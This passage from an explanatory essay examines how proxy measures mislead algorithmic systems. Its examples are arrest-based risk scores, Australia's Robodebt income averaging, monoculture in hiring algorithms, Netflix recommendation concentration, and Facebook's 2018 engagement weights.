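The same mechanism probably operates elsewhere, because institutions often record their own decisions more thoroughly than the facts behind them. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing software trained on recorded crime, which rises wherever police look harder.

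### Why extra information can make predictions worse

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that when the label is a proxy, a new input can improve a model's predictions of the label while making its predictions of the goal worse. Developers therefore can't always fix a poor prediction by adding data, though they often try to, reasoning that the model will use whatever helps and ignore the rest.

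One example is the risk score that an American judge may consult when deciding whether to detain someone after an arrest. The judge wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, but developers train the scores on later arrests or convictions. Arrests depend on where people live as well as what they do, because police patrol some districts more heavily than others.

Suppose that police make an arrest for half of all offences in a heavily policed district and a tenth in a lightly policed one. Offenders in both districts average 10 minor offences a year. Last year a man in the first district committed 4 offences and a man in the second committed 20, so each has two arrests on his record. People's behaviour tends to drift back towards the average, and next year each man moves halfway there, the first to 7 offences and the second to 15.

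A model given only the arrest records gives both men the same score. If it is also given the district, it can correctly predict 3.5 arrests for the first man, who will commit 7 offences, and 1.5 for the second, who will commit 15. The extra information makes the forecast of arrests more accurate, but it wrongly ranks the first man as the higher risk.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues turn this into a rule. Among people who are alike on all the other inputs, if the extra input is positively correlated with the proxy but negatively correlated with the true outcome, or the reverse, leaving it out will generally improve predictions of the true outcome. Their proof of this simple form assumes that the model's prediction changes linearly with the extra input. They also prove that more information generally helps when the proxy is just the true outcome plus independent random noise.

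The rule could be tested only partly on real arrests. The data covered 25,918 felony cases from one American county but not crimes that the police never discovered, so those were simulated under a range of assumptions. Leaving out the district improved the predictions if, among people of the same age with the same number of past arrests, those from heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend. Including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest data alone cannot show which assumption is true.

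Medical records allow a fuller test, because they contain a measure of health as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used the artificial dataset that Obermeyer's team released, which imitates the original records without exposing any patient. They trained two models to predict future cost. One had 150 inputs, including past spending, race, sex and age, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients, however many places were available.

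Past spending helps predict next year's bill partly because it shows which of two equally sick patients tends to get treatment. A model that picks up this pattern ranks the better-served patient higher. Leaving out such inputs is a useful precaution when a developer has only a proxy label, but someone still has to judge which inputs mostly describe access to care. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring the true outcome for a small sample of people when measuring it for everyone would cost too much.

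### Australia's Robodebt scheme

A proxy can fail in the same way without machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their wages, and it relied on simple division. Australian law based these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that help arrived when money was short. But the tax office had only the totals that employers reported, often for a whole financial year.

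For years before the scheme began, the welfare department had compared these totals with people's own declarations and treated a mismatch as a reason to look more closely. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to the overview by the later Royal Commission into the scheme, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if the mismatch remained, asked employers for details.

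Robodebt used the mismatch to raise debts. The system prompted recipients to explain it online. If they did not reply, could not explain it or agreed with the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the fortnights in the period. Wherever the average was higher than the benefit rules allowed, it recorded an overpayment and issued a demand for repayment.

Take a woman who earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and earns nothing while on benefit for the other half. She declares all this truthfully. Her employer reports 26,000 dollars for the financial year, and the system divides it by 26 and records 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. She now appears to have hidden 1,000 dollars of income in each of the 13 fortnights when she had none.

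Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above 100 dollars a fortnight. The system calculates that she was overpaid 450 dollars in each of those 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in total. The scheme could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the false debt to 6,435 dollars.

The average is 1,000 dollars below her actual income in each fortnight she works and 1,000 above it in each fortnight afterwards. These errors cancel out over the year, but the errors in her benefit do not, because she claimed only when the average was too high. A man who earned exactly 1,000 dollars every fortnight would have the same yearly total, and the average would match his income each time.

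The scheme applied averaging only to people who had claimed benefits, and people mostly claim when their income has dropped. A test on the whole workforce, where many people draw a steady wage, might therefore make averaging look accurate. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, Professor Whiteford draws on official data he analysed for the Royal Commission to report that almost nobody with earnings had a completely stable income, and that many recipients were on benefit for only part of a financial year. In an article for Austaxpolicy, he explains that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

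### What happened when the human checks went

The scheme's savings depended on removing staff from the process. The government expected the package containing the scheme to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years, mostly from the scheme itself, and planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years. In September 2016 the department went from a trial with about 1,000 recipients to sending 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of files its officers had previously reviewed in a year.

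The burden of proof moved to recipients. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep them for six months. Staff left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would respond online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

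Some of them had replied exactly as the letter asked. They confirmed the employer's total because it was correct for the year, and nobody warned them that the system would then average it.

The older checks had also made a mismatch look like a more reliable proxy for debt than it was. Officers had picked the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. The Royal Commission thought those files had probably yielded most of the money owed for each year. The government then extended recovery to hundreds of thousands of smaller mismatches, which were much weaker evidence of debt.

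### The legal outcome and the compensation

Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while it was preparing the proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors because it did not have enough evidence admissible in a criminal court.

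The Commonwealth Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and the Federal Court ruled against the scheme late that year. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* recounts that in 2020 the government agreed to settle a class action and reduced all averaged debts to zero. In its 2023 final report, the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

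Estimates of Robodebt's size depend on the measure used. Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than 750 million dollars from 381,000 people. The government that later set up the Royal Commission refers to more than 500,000 victims (Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

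Compensating people has taken much longer than raising the debts did. The first settlement paid about 112 million dollars in 2022, separate from refunds. Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement* compares this payment to interest on the money people had repaid. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further 475 million dollars for the harm people had suffered, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it. That is an average of 3,800 dollars each. The lawyers running the settlement expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but claimants who choose an individual assessment will have to wait until at least mid-2028.

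### When groups disagree about what is good

In both the American and Australian cases, people broadly agreed on the goal. Hospitals wanted to help the sickest patients, and the law required benefits to be based on actual income. A better measure could therefore have served everyone, but no single measure can do that if groups want different things from a system.

Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, argue that this problem grows with the number of people a system serves. Scaling laws describe how an AI model's performance improves predictably as developers use more data, larger models or more computing power. "Performance" here means a score on a chosen metric, which is only a proxy for the model's quality. The metric omits some aspects of quality, and the test data may also leave out some of the people the model serves.

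One argument is that the risk of the chosen metric conflicting with some group's idea of quality grows with the size of the dataset. A model's score depends on whose data the developers test it on, and larger datasets contain data from more distinct groups of people. Those groups can have incompatible ideas of good output. For example, a program that suggests the next word as someone types may suit scientific writing but be a nuisance in a poem.

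Conflicts between groups' standards could multiply quickly as the number of groups grows. Five groups form 10 pairs, and 50 groups form 1,225. If each pair had an independent 1 per cent chance of holding incompatible standards, the chance of at least one conflict would be about 10 per cent with five groups and almost 100 per cent with 50.

Diaz and Madaio cite measurements relevant to parts of the argument, though they ran no experiment of their own. Awad and colleagues asked people in 233 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should kill if a death were unavoidable, and the answers differed markedly between cultures. Other researchers found that people from different demographic groups often disagree about which language is toxic. These results support the third step.

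Evidence for the fourth step is weaker. Diaz and Madaio point out that models trained on many languages can get worse at each of them, with the largest losses in languages that have little data. They also cite a finding by Birhane and colleagues that image models trained on a larger dataset were more likely to label Black people's faces as criminal. Both results show that scaling up can harm particular groups, but not that those groups had different standards, since speakers of every language presumably want accurate text and nobody wants to be mistaken for a criminal. To test the fourth step directly, researchers would have to let many groups choose their own metrics and track each one as the data grew.

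The second step is also weaker than it sounds. A growing dataset will keep adding groups for a while, but the number of groups large enough to matter may level off long before the data stops growing. And disagreement does no harm if a system can treat people differently. A tutoring program could prepare pupils at one school for exams and give pupils at another school long, open problems. If the program is deployed uniformly, somebody has to decide whose standard counts. Developers make the same kind of decision when they average many people's preferences to train a chatbot.

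Diaz and Madaio suggest that communities should help choose the metrics and that developers should report results for each community separately. They also propose judging a model by how well it serves the worst-served group, according to that group's own values. They acknowledge that most methods for settling conflicts of values come from town halls and small workshops, and may not work for a system with a global public. They also acknowledge that some groups hold values a developer should not serve, so somebody would still have to decide which groups' standards to leave out.

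## Is one shared system worse than many different ones?

If no single standard suits everyone, different offices, schools or employers could use different systems. How much this helps depends on which parts of the systems differ.

Suppose that 100 benefit offices each estimate how much support people in their area need. Each office's estimate has an error with a spread (standard deviation) of 1, and the errors are independent. Some offices pay too much and others too little, so the errors partly cancel, and the average error across the country has a spread of only 0.1 (1 divided by the square root of 100). If all 100 offices instead use one equally accurate system, they all make the same error. The average error then has a spread of 1, and the offices all overpay or all underpay at the same time.

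Now suppose the offices build 100 different models that all rely on the same proxy, such as last year's medical bills. Part of each office's error comes from its model and part from the proxy. The model errors largely cancel across the country, but the proxy error does not cancel because it is the same everywhere. The results below assume that each part has a spread of 1.

| What the offices share | Spread of one office's error | Spread of the average error |
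|---|---|---|
| Neither model nor proxy | 1.41 | 0.14 |
| The proxy only | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| The model and the proxy | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Replacing one model with 100 removes less than a third of the spread in the average error. Replacing the single proxy with 100 unrelated ones as well removes nine-tenths of it.

Algorithmic monoculture means that a single algorithm makes all decisions of one kind, and polyculture means that many different algorithms do. The terms come from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole region's harvest if every farmer plants the same crop. Most research on monoculture compares models but does not examine the proxy they predict. An organisation that changes supplier may get a new model with the same proxy, as in American health care, where predicting cost was standard across the industry.

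### How a better algorithm can leave two firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that sharing an algorithm can do harm even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm, then hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. The recruiters are less accurate than the algorithm, but they make independent mistakes, while firms that use the algorithm get identical rankings.

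In a small example, three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. In one of the error models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the probability of a ranking is multiplied by a fixed factor for every pair of candidates in the wrong order. Here the factor is 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm. A recruiter then puts the best candidate first 57.1 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 59.8 per cent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

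| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each firm hires better people by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each gets 123.6 when it could have had 124.1.

The firm that hires second bears the loss. Its own recruiter would give it a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates, but with the shared algorithm it has to take the second name on the same list. If the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas two recruiters would each have to make the mistake separately. In the example, the best candidate goes without a job 12.7 per cent of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6 per cent when both use recruiters.

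This happens only when the algorithm is slightly better than the recruiters. If it put the best candidate first more than about 60.5 per cent of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. Below about 59.3 per cent, they would not both choose it.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in this error model, some algorithm has this effect whatever the candidates are worth. In one of their examples the total value of the people hired falls by about 4 per cent, and in another, with three firms, the average falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing an algorithm matters only through its accuracy. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) measures the loss more generally and concludes that monoculture is "not that bad", though this applies mainly to rankings that are more likely than not to order any two candidates correctly.

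A second recruiter helps most when the two recruiters make different mistakes. If both use attendance at the same few universities as a proxy for ability, the second opinion adds much less.

### A market with many firms

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the comparison to many firms, and to applicants who prefer some firms to others. In the model, there are fewer jobs than applicants, and firms can only estimate each applicant's true value. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimated value is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best. Under monoculture, all firms share one estimate of each applicant, while under polyculture each firm makes its own independent estimate.

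Under polyculture, an applicant gets a job if the highest of many firms' estimates clears the cutoff. Every applicant gets the same number of tries, so luck tends to even out. If errors follow a standard normal distribution and there are 100 firms, an applicant's highest estimate is about 2.5 above their true value, with a spread of 0.4, compared with 1 for a single estimate. The highest estimate therefore ranks applicants more reliably, and as the number of firms grows, almost all the jobs go to the best applicants. The proof requires errors with a lighter tail than an exponential distribution, which was also the boundary for safe optimisation of a proxy.

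Firms do better under polyculture, but applicants as a group do better under monoculture, because anyone who clears the shared cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice. Under polyculture, more people have to settle for a firm they like less. The number of people without a job is the same either way. With 1,000 applicants and 500 jobs, it is 500.

Polyculture also gives a larger advantage to people who can afford to apply more often. Peng and Garg cite figures from American college admissions, where applicants who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. They do not address whether one algorithm could spread a racial or social bias across the whole market.

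### People whom every system rejects

Better average results do little for somebody who cannot find work anywhere. Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one arbitrary decision is not usually a moral concern, but it becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because a person may then lose access to a wide range of opportunities for no good reason. An earlier conference version (2021) notes that one system can replace thousands of human decision-makers, each with her own criteria, "some good, some bad, and some arbitrary".

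*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem outcome homogenisation and proposes a way to measure it. The measure is the share of people whom every system fails, divided by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If three systems each fail a tenth of people, independent failures would leave 1 person in 1,000 failed by all three. If the actual figure is 20 in 1,000, the measure is 20. In experiments on three datasets, models with the same training data reliably failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for models built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

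*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems on each of eleven datasets, using systems from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one speech dataset, the systems had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. All three got the same recording wrong in 12.9 per cent of cases, compared with about 2.7 per cent expected from independent errors.

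Improving one of the three systems did little for the people whom all three failed. On average, cases that the other two also got wrong made up 27 per cent of those a system could have improved, but only 10 per cent of those it did improve. Human judgement was not always more varied than the models'. When Toups and colleagues studied images of skin disease, the dermatologists' results overlapped more.

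Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) made a larger measurement from real hiring in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using records of about 4.2 million applications from pymetrics, a company that used online games to screen applicants for 156 employers. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how other people in its database played. It used hundreds of models, but they all relied on the same kind of proxy for ability, playing like people who already had the job.

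The models turned down 41.8 per cent of applications on average. At that rate, if decisions were independent, about 3 per cent of people who applied for four jobs would be rejected from all four, but the actual figure was 10 per cent. Among people who applied for ten jobs, 4 per cent got no recommendation. One reason is that pymetrics reused each person's game results for 330 days, so playing badly once could affect every application a person made during that time.

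The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a random sample of applicants through 495 of its models. None of the 939 applicants with usable results failed every model, and the least successful passed 52. But people do not apply for every job. When the researchers simulated applications to a plausible range of jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected from every job they applied for below 1 in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

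For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce, so Bommasani's team suggests that the extra overlap may be distinctive of screening by one supplier. But Kline's team had made the applications about equally appealing, and employers who agreed completely about which applicants were strong could still appear independent if all the applicants were similar. The pymetrics records also contain no separate measure of ability, so some people whom every model rejected may have been unsuitable for every job they applied for.

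### How much agreement is too much?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that measurements of monoculture depend on how much agreement the analyst expects. Suppose half the questions are hard, and two models each answer 90 per cent of the easy questions and 50 per cent of the hard ones correctly, with otherwise independent errors. Each model is wrong 30 per cent of the time, so a baseline calculated only from overall accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 9 per cent of questions. Both are actually wrong on 13 per cent, because they are both wrong on 1 per cent of easy questions and 25 per cent of hard ones.

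Jo and colleagues reanalysed two datasets of language models' answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 72 models and the other 451. Earlier studies had found striking agreement in these data. When Jo and colleagues adjusted the baseline for the difficulty of each question, the excess agreement mostly shrank sharply, and some correlations became slightly negative.

However, analysts have to estimate how hard each question is from the same answers they use to measure similarity, which can hide real similarity. When Jo and colleagues analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared almost independent, because any question they all got wrong looked hard. The similarity appeared once the researchers added other companies' models, which disagreed with OpenAI's on some of those questions. The researchers also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

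They advise analysts to choose baselines on theoretical grounds, try several, and investigate any differences in the results. They conclude that some monoculture remains in the larger collection, because the models cluster by developer and model family. They cannot settle the question for the smaller collection.

Toups and colleagues chose independence as their baseline because what is hard for one judge may be easy for another. This makes sense for measuring harm, since a person whom every system fails is equally badly off whatever the cause. Jo and colleagues' approach is better for deciding whether more varied models would help.

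Neither approach can detect a shared proxy. Both count a model as wrong when its output differs from the recorded answer. If that answer is a poor proxy, models that all reproduce it perfectly appear to have no errors in common.

### The case for monoculture

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm model. The paper focuses on hiring and considers an extreme form of monoculture, in which algorithms rank all the candidates and no human is involved. Hedden and Raghavan reason that if this form is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too.

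Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will go without a job whether the firms share one system or use different ones. Even with a shared ranking, a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because each person hired leaves the list and everyone below moves up. Creel has argued that only applicants whom a screening tool passes on to a human have had a chance at the job, and that a shared tool gives fewer people that chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the others also had a chance before the tool screened them out. They add that being considered by a human is usually worth little to someone who does not get the job, though an interview may provide practice or encouragement.

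This argument shows that the same number of people miss out, but it doesn't show that they are the people who should. In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture is more likely than a mix of systems to exclude strong applicants whom firms would have hired with perfect information. Hedden and Raghavan themselves mention Kyle Behm, whose story Cathy O'Neil told in a 2016 book. Firms rejected Behm repeatedly, and he then learned that they all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition.

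With no information about the algorithms, monoculture and polyculture are equally likely to exclude any given group entirely. One algorithm is more likely to be biased against a group than 90 are to share that bias, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can miss out under polyculture without any algorithm ranking them near the bottom. If all 90 firms rank a candidate second and each has a different favourite, that candidate gets no job. Polyculture is safer if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, but monoculture is safer if none does.

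They add that one system may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because a single ranking determines the result. But an inspector who checks only the overall results can miss it. Across all of pymetrics' decisions, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of White applicants, close enough to pass the usual American test for possible discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues separately tested each job with enough data, 10.6 per cent of those jobs failed for Black applicants.

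Another objection is that a fixed shared ranking leaves each candidate either certain of a job or with no chance of one. Hedden and Raghavan reply that algorithms can include randomness, and that candidates are not equally qualified. Even if fairness required giving one candidate a 90 per cent chance and another 10 per cent, giving the stronger candidate the job would come closer to those chances than tossing a coin. The same people also need not lose every year, because a decent algorithm will change its rankings as people gain experience.

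The evidence on gaming is mixed. Under monoculture, a trick that fools the shared algorithm works at every firm. With many algorithms, real improvement is worth more because it raises every score a little. But an applicant might still do best by learning to fool one firm's test and ignoring the rest. Averaging several tests into one score could discourage this.

Hedden and Raghavan take the argument about accuracy more seriously. They accept that many independent judgements can outperform a single one, but doubt that real judgements are independent, since recruiters in different firms tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents. Peng and Garg's result can also reverse if errors have a long tail, in which case polyculture with many firms gives every candidate the same chance regardless of ability. And a firm that can find good people whom others overlook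 has a reason to stop using the shared algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan cite a proof that the best possible result is at most twice as good as what firms achieve when they choose for themselves, and the gap is often much smaller.

A shared system can also be an ensemble, which combines many models by, for example, averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ensemble chose the best people, separate models did almost as well, and a single ordinary model did worse. The ensemble did best because it used every model's estimate in every decision, while each firm with a separate model used only its own. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building an ensemble may cost too much, since somebody has to collect the data and maintain all the models. An ensemble also cannot correct a proxy that all its models share.

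The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that a shared system may stop trying alternatives too soon. If treatment B is better than treatment A but does badly in its first few patients, a system that always recommends the treatment with the best record will switch everyone to A, and B's record will never recover because nobody tries it again. If 20 hospitals keep separate records, B is unlikely to start badly in all of them. They prove that, over a long enough period, the better option is more likely to go unidentified when records are shared. Deliberate experiments can prevent this, and most large online platforms already run some.

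### When everyone can lose at once

The argument about numbers works because jobs are scarce. Hedden and Raghavan think it also applies roughly to loans and college places. They accept that it fails for film awards, because every jury could give its prize to the same actor. They leave open whether it applies to medicine and criminal justice.

Under Robodebt, sparing one person a false debt did not mean billing another, and one faulty calculation could affect everyone whose income it averaged. Similarly, every pupil who uses the tutoring program can learn less at the same time. In such cases, monoculture can increase the number of people harmed at once.

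Using many different systems does not necessarily reduce the average harm. Suppose that ten offices handle a million benefit claimants, and that any new system has a 10 per cent chance of a fault that creates a false debt for everyone it handles.

| | One shared system | Ten independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of false debts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance that all million people get one | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |
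| Chance that somebody gets one | 10% | 65% |

Separate systems are better if harm grows faster than the number of people affected. A million false debts may overwhelm courts and advice services that could cope with 100,000. Staff are also more likely to notice a fault if neighbouring offices get different results. But ten systems need ten inspections, and a fault that affects fewer people may attract less attention. If the fault lies in a proxy that all ten offices use, the chance that everyone gets a false debt returns to 10 per cent.

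Having many different systems also helps people less when they cannot choose between them. A job applicant can try another employer, and a patient can sometimes ask another doctor, but they may not get a real second opinion if it comes from the same model. A benefit claimant usually has to deal with one agency, and a pupil has to use the program their school provides.

The argument about exploration is stronger outside hiring. Some firms have to try candidates further down the list because two firms cannot employ the same person. Hospitals don't face that limit, so they can all prescribe the same treatment. Hedden and Raghavan's point about inspection also applies outside hiring, though a system that is easy to inspect can still do harm for years, as Robodebt did.

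### Randomising decisions and keeping several models

Some critics of monoculture want to make decisions partly random. According to Hedden and Raghavan, Creel favours having individual firms randomise when they screen applications, and Jain, Creel and Wilson argue for some randomness whenever machine learning helps to allocate something scarce. They draw on the philosopher John Broome, who defends weighted lotteries in which everyone with a claim gets a chance and people with stronger claims get a better one. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this, and suggest that scarce goods should perhaps go to the people with the strongest claims.

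A lottery makes the most sense near a cutoff, where a small error can decide the result. It cannot correct a bad proxy, because the proxy sets the odds. If the insurer in the earlier example held a lottery weighted by past spending, members of group B would still get worse odds than equally sick members of group A. A lottery also doesn't help people who all receive the same faulty service.

A supplier could instead give different models to different clients. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how well this can work when all the models are trained on one dataset. Some errors depend on random choices during training, so another training run may avoid them. If the training method is stable enough from one dataset to another, the chance that every model makes such an error falls exponentially as the number of models grows.

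Other errors come from gaps in the data, which retraining on the same data cannot fill. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 is a well-qualified applicant with an unusual background. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37 per cent chance of including no such applicants, and every model trained on that sample may then reject them all. With a sample of 5,000, the chance of including none falls to 0.7 per cent.

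Cohen and colleagues assume that the recorded answers are correct. If those answers are a poor proxy, neither more data of the same kind nor more models will help. But systems built on different proxies might disagree about the people whom one of the proxies misrepresents, which would give staff a reason to examine those cases.

### One objective with varied results

A single system can give different people different things. Netflix, for example, recommends different films and programmes to each subscriber. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. All the researchers worked at Netflix. One group of subscribers kept the old recommendation system, while the other received each improvement as it was released.

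The improvements made recommendations more varied across the population. They shifted recommendations away from the most popular 5 per cent of titles, mostly towards moderately popular ones, with little change for the least popular half. The researchers measured concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share of the total, which gives a high figure when a few titles dominate. Concentration fell by 5.7 per cent for recommendations and 1.2 per cent for plays, while viewing hours rose by 0.37 per cent. Aridor and colleagues think this happened because recommenders default to popular titles when evidence about someone's tastes is weak, and better models extract more from the same data.

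Netflix optimises the same signals for all its subscribers, such as plays and thumbs-up ratings, as proxies for whether they will keep subscribing. Personalisation changes which titles a subscriber sees, but not what counts as a good recommendation. The tutoring program could likewise set different exercises for every pupil and still optimise the number completed.

Subscribers gave 0.57 per cent more positive ratings in total, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly, possibly because the extra titles they tried were ones they liked less. None of these measures can show whether subscribers wanted to spend more time watching.

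## What has engagement ranking shown about proxies for what people want?

Social media feeds, like Netflix's recommendations, show each person something different but pursue the same objective for everyone. For feeds, that objective is mostly engagement, such as liking, replying to, sharing or lingering on a post. Companies use engagement as a proxy for what people want to see, partly because users produce a record of it whenever they open the app. Researchers have compared that record with what users say they want.

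### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens a feed, the software gathers candidate posts and predicts how likely that person is to take each of several actions on each post. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest totals first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) explains that in April 2023 Twitter, now called X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying, watching a video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

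The predictions come from data, but someone at the company has to choose the weights. Suppose the feed has two candidate posts for one reader, one explaining a change to local bus routes and the other demanding that the city ban cyclists.

| | Bus routes | Ban cyclists |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (weight 1) | 10% | 4% |
| Chance of a share (weight 2) | 3% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 5% |
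| Total score if a reply has weight 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Total score if a reply has weight 27 | 0.43 | 1.43 |

The posts swap places in the ranking once the weight on replies passes 2, although the reader's likely behaviour does not change. The reader may well be replying to call the idea foolish, and the formula gives that reply the same weight as a thank-you. A weight of 27 is realistic. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports that X weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, according to documentation Twitter published in 2023.

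### Facebook's change of weights in 2018

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour what it called "meaningful social interactions". In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here's What's Changing*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, described the aim as more connection with people and less solitary consumption of media. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the change would be better for users' well-being and he expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

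Facebook also had a commercial motive, which Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal investigation that drew on internal documents. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. One measure therefore had to serve two goals, and it could serve one without serving the other.

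Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. According to Metz's CNN report, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write. They gave a like 1 point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text 5 points, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare 30 points. The formula could then multiply the total by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

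These weights mixed what people found meaningful with what made them post more. Many of the users surveyed put little value on having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with a few words added could earn 30 points. A comment counted as significant if it had at least about five different words, whatever its tone. A five-word insult from a stranger was therefore worth 9 points (30 × 0.3), nine times the basic value of a like.

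The change worked by the company's main measures. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. One internal memo recorded that users found posts from close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts now did best. A BuzzFeed post mocking white people had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while its articles on animals and self-care did poorly. BuzzFeed had its own interest in complaining, since it depended on Facebook for traffic. But in November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks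 when the comments under them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites.

One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80 per cent negative. Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Politicians have a reason to blame an algorithm for their own behaviour, and none of this evidence isolates the effect of the weights. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, replied that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed.

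Facebook's staff proposed several corrections. One reduced a boost for posts that the software predicted would keep drawing comments and shares as they passed down a long chain of reshares. Early tests suggested that this limited the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 the company adopted it for health and civic topics. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, then proposed using it more widely. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the proxy that the change was meant to correct.

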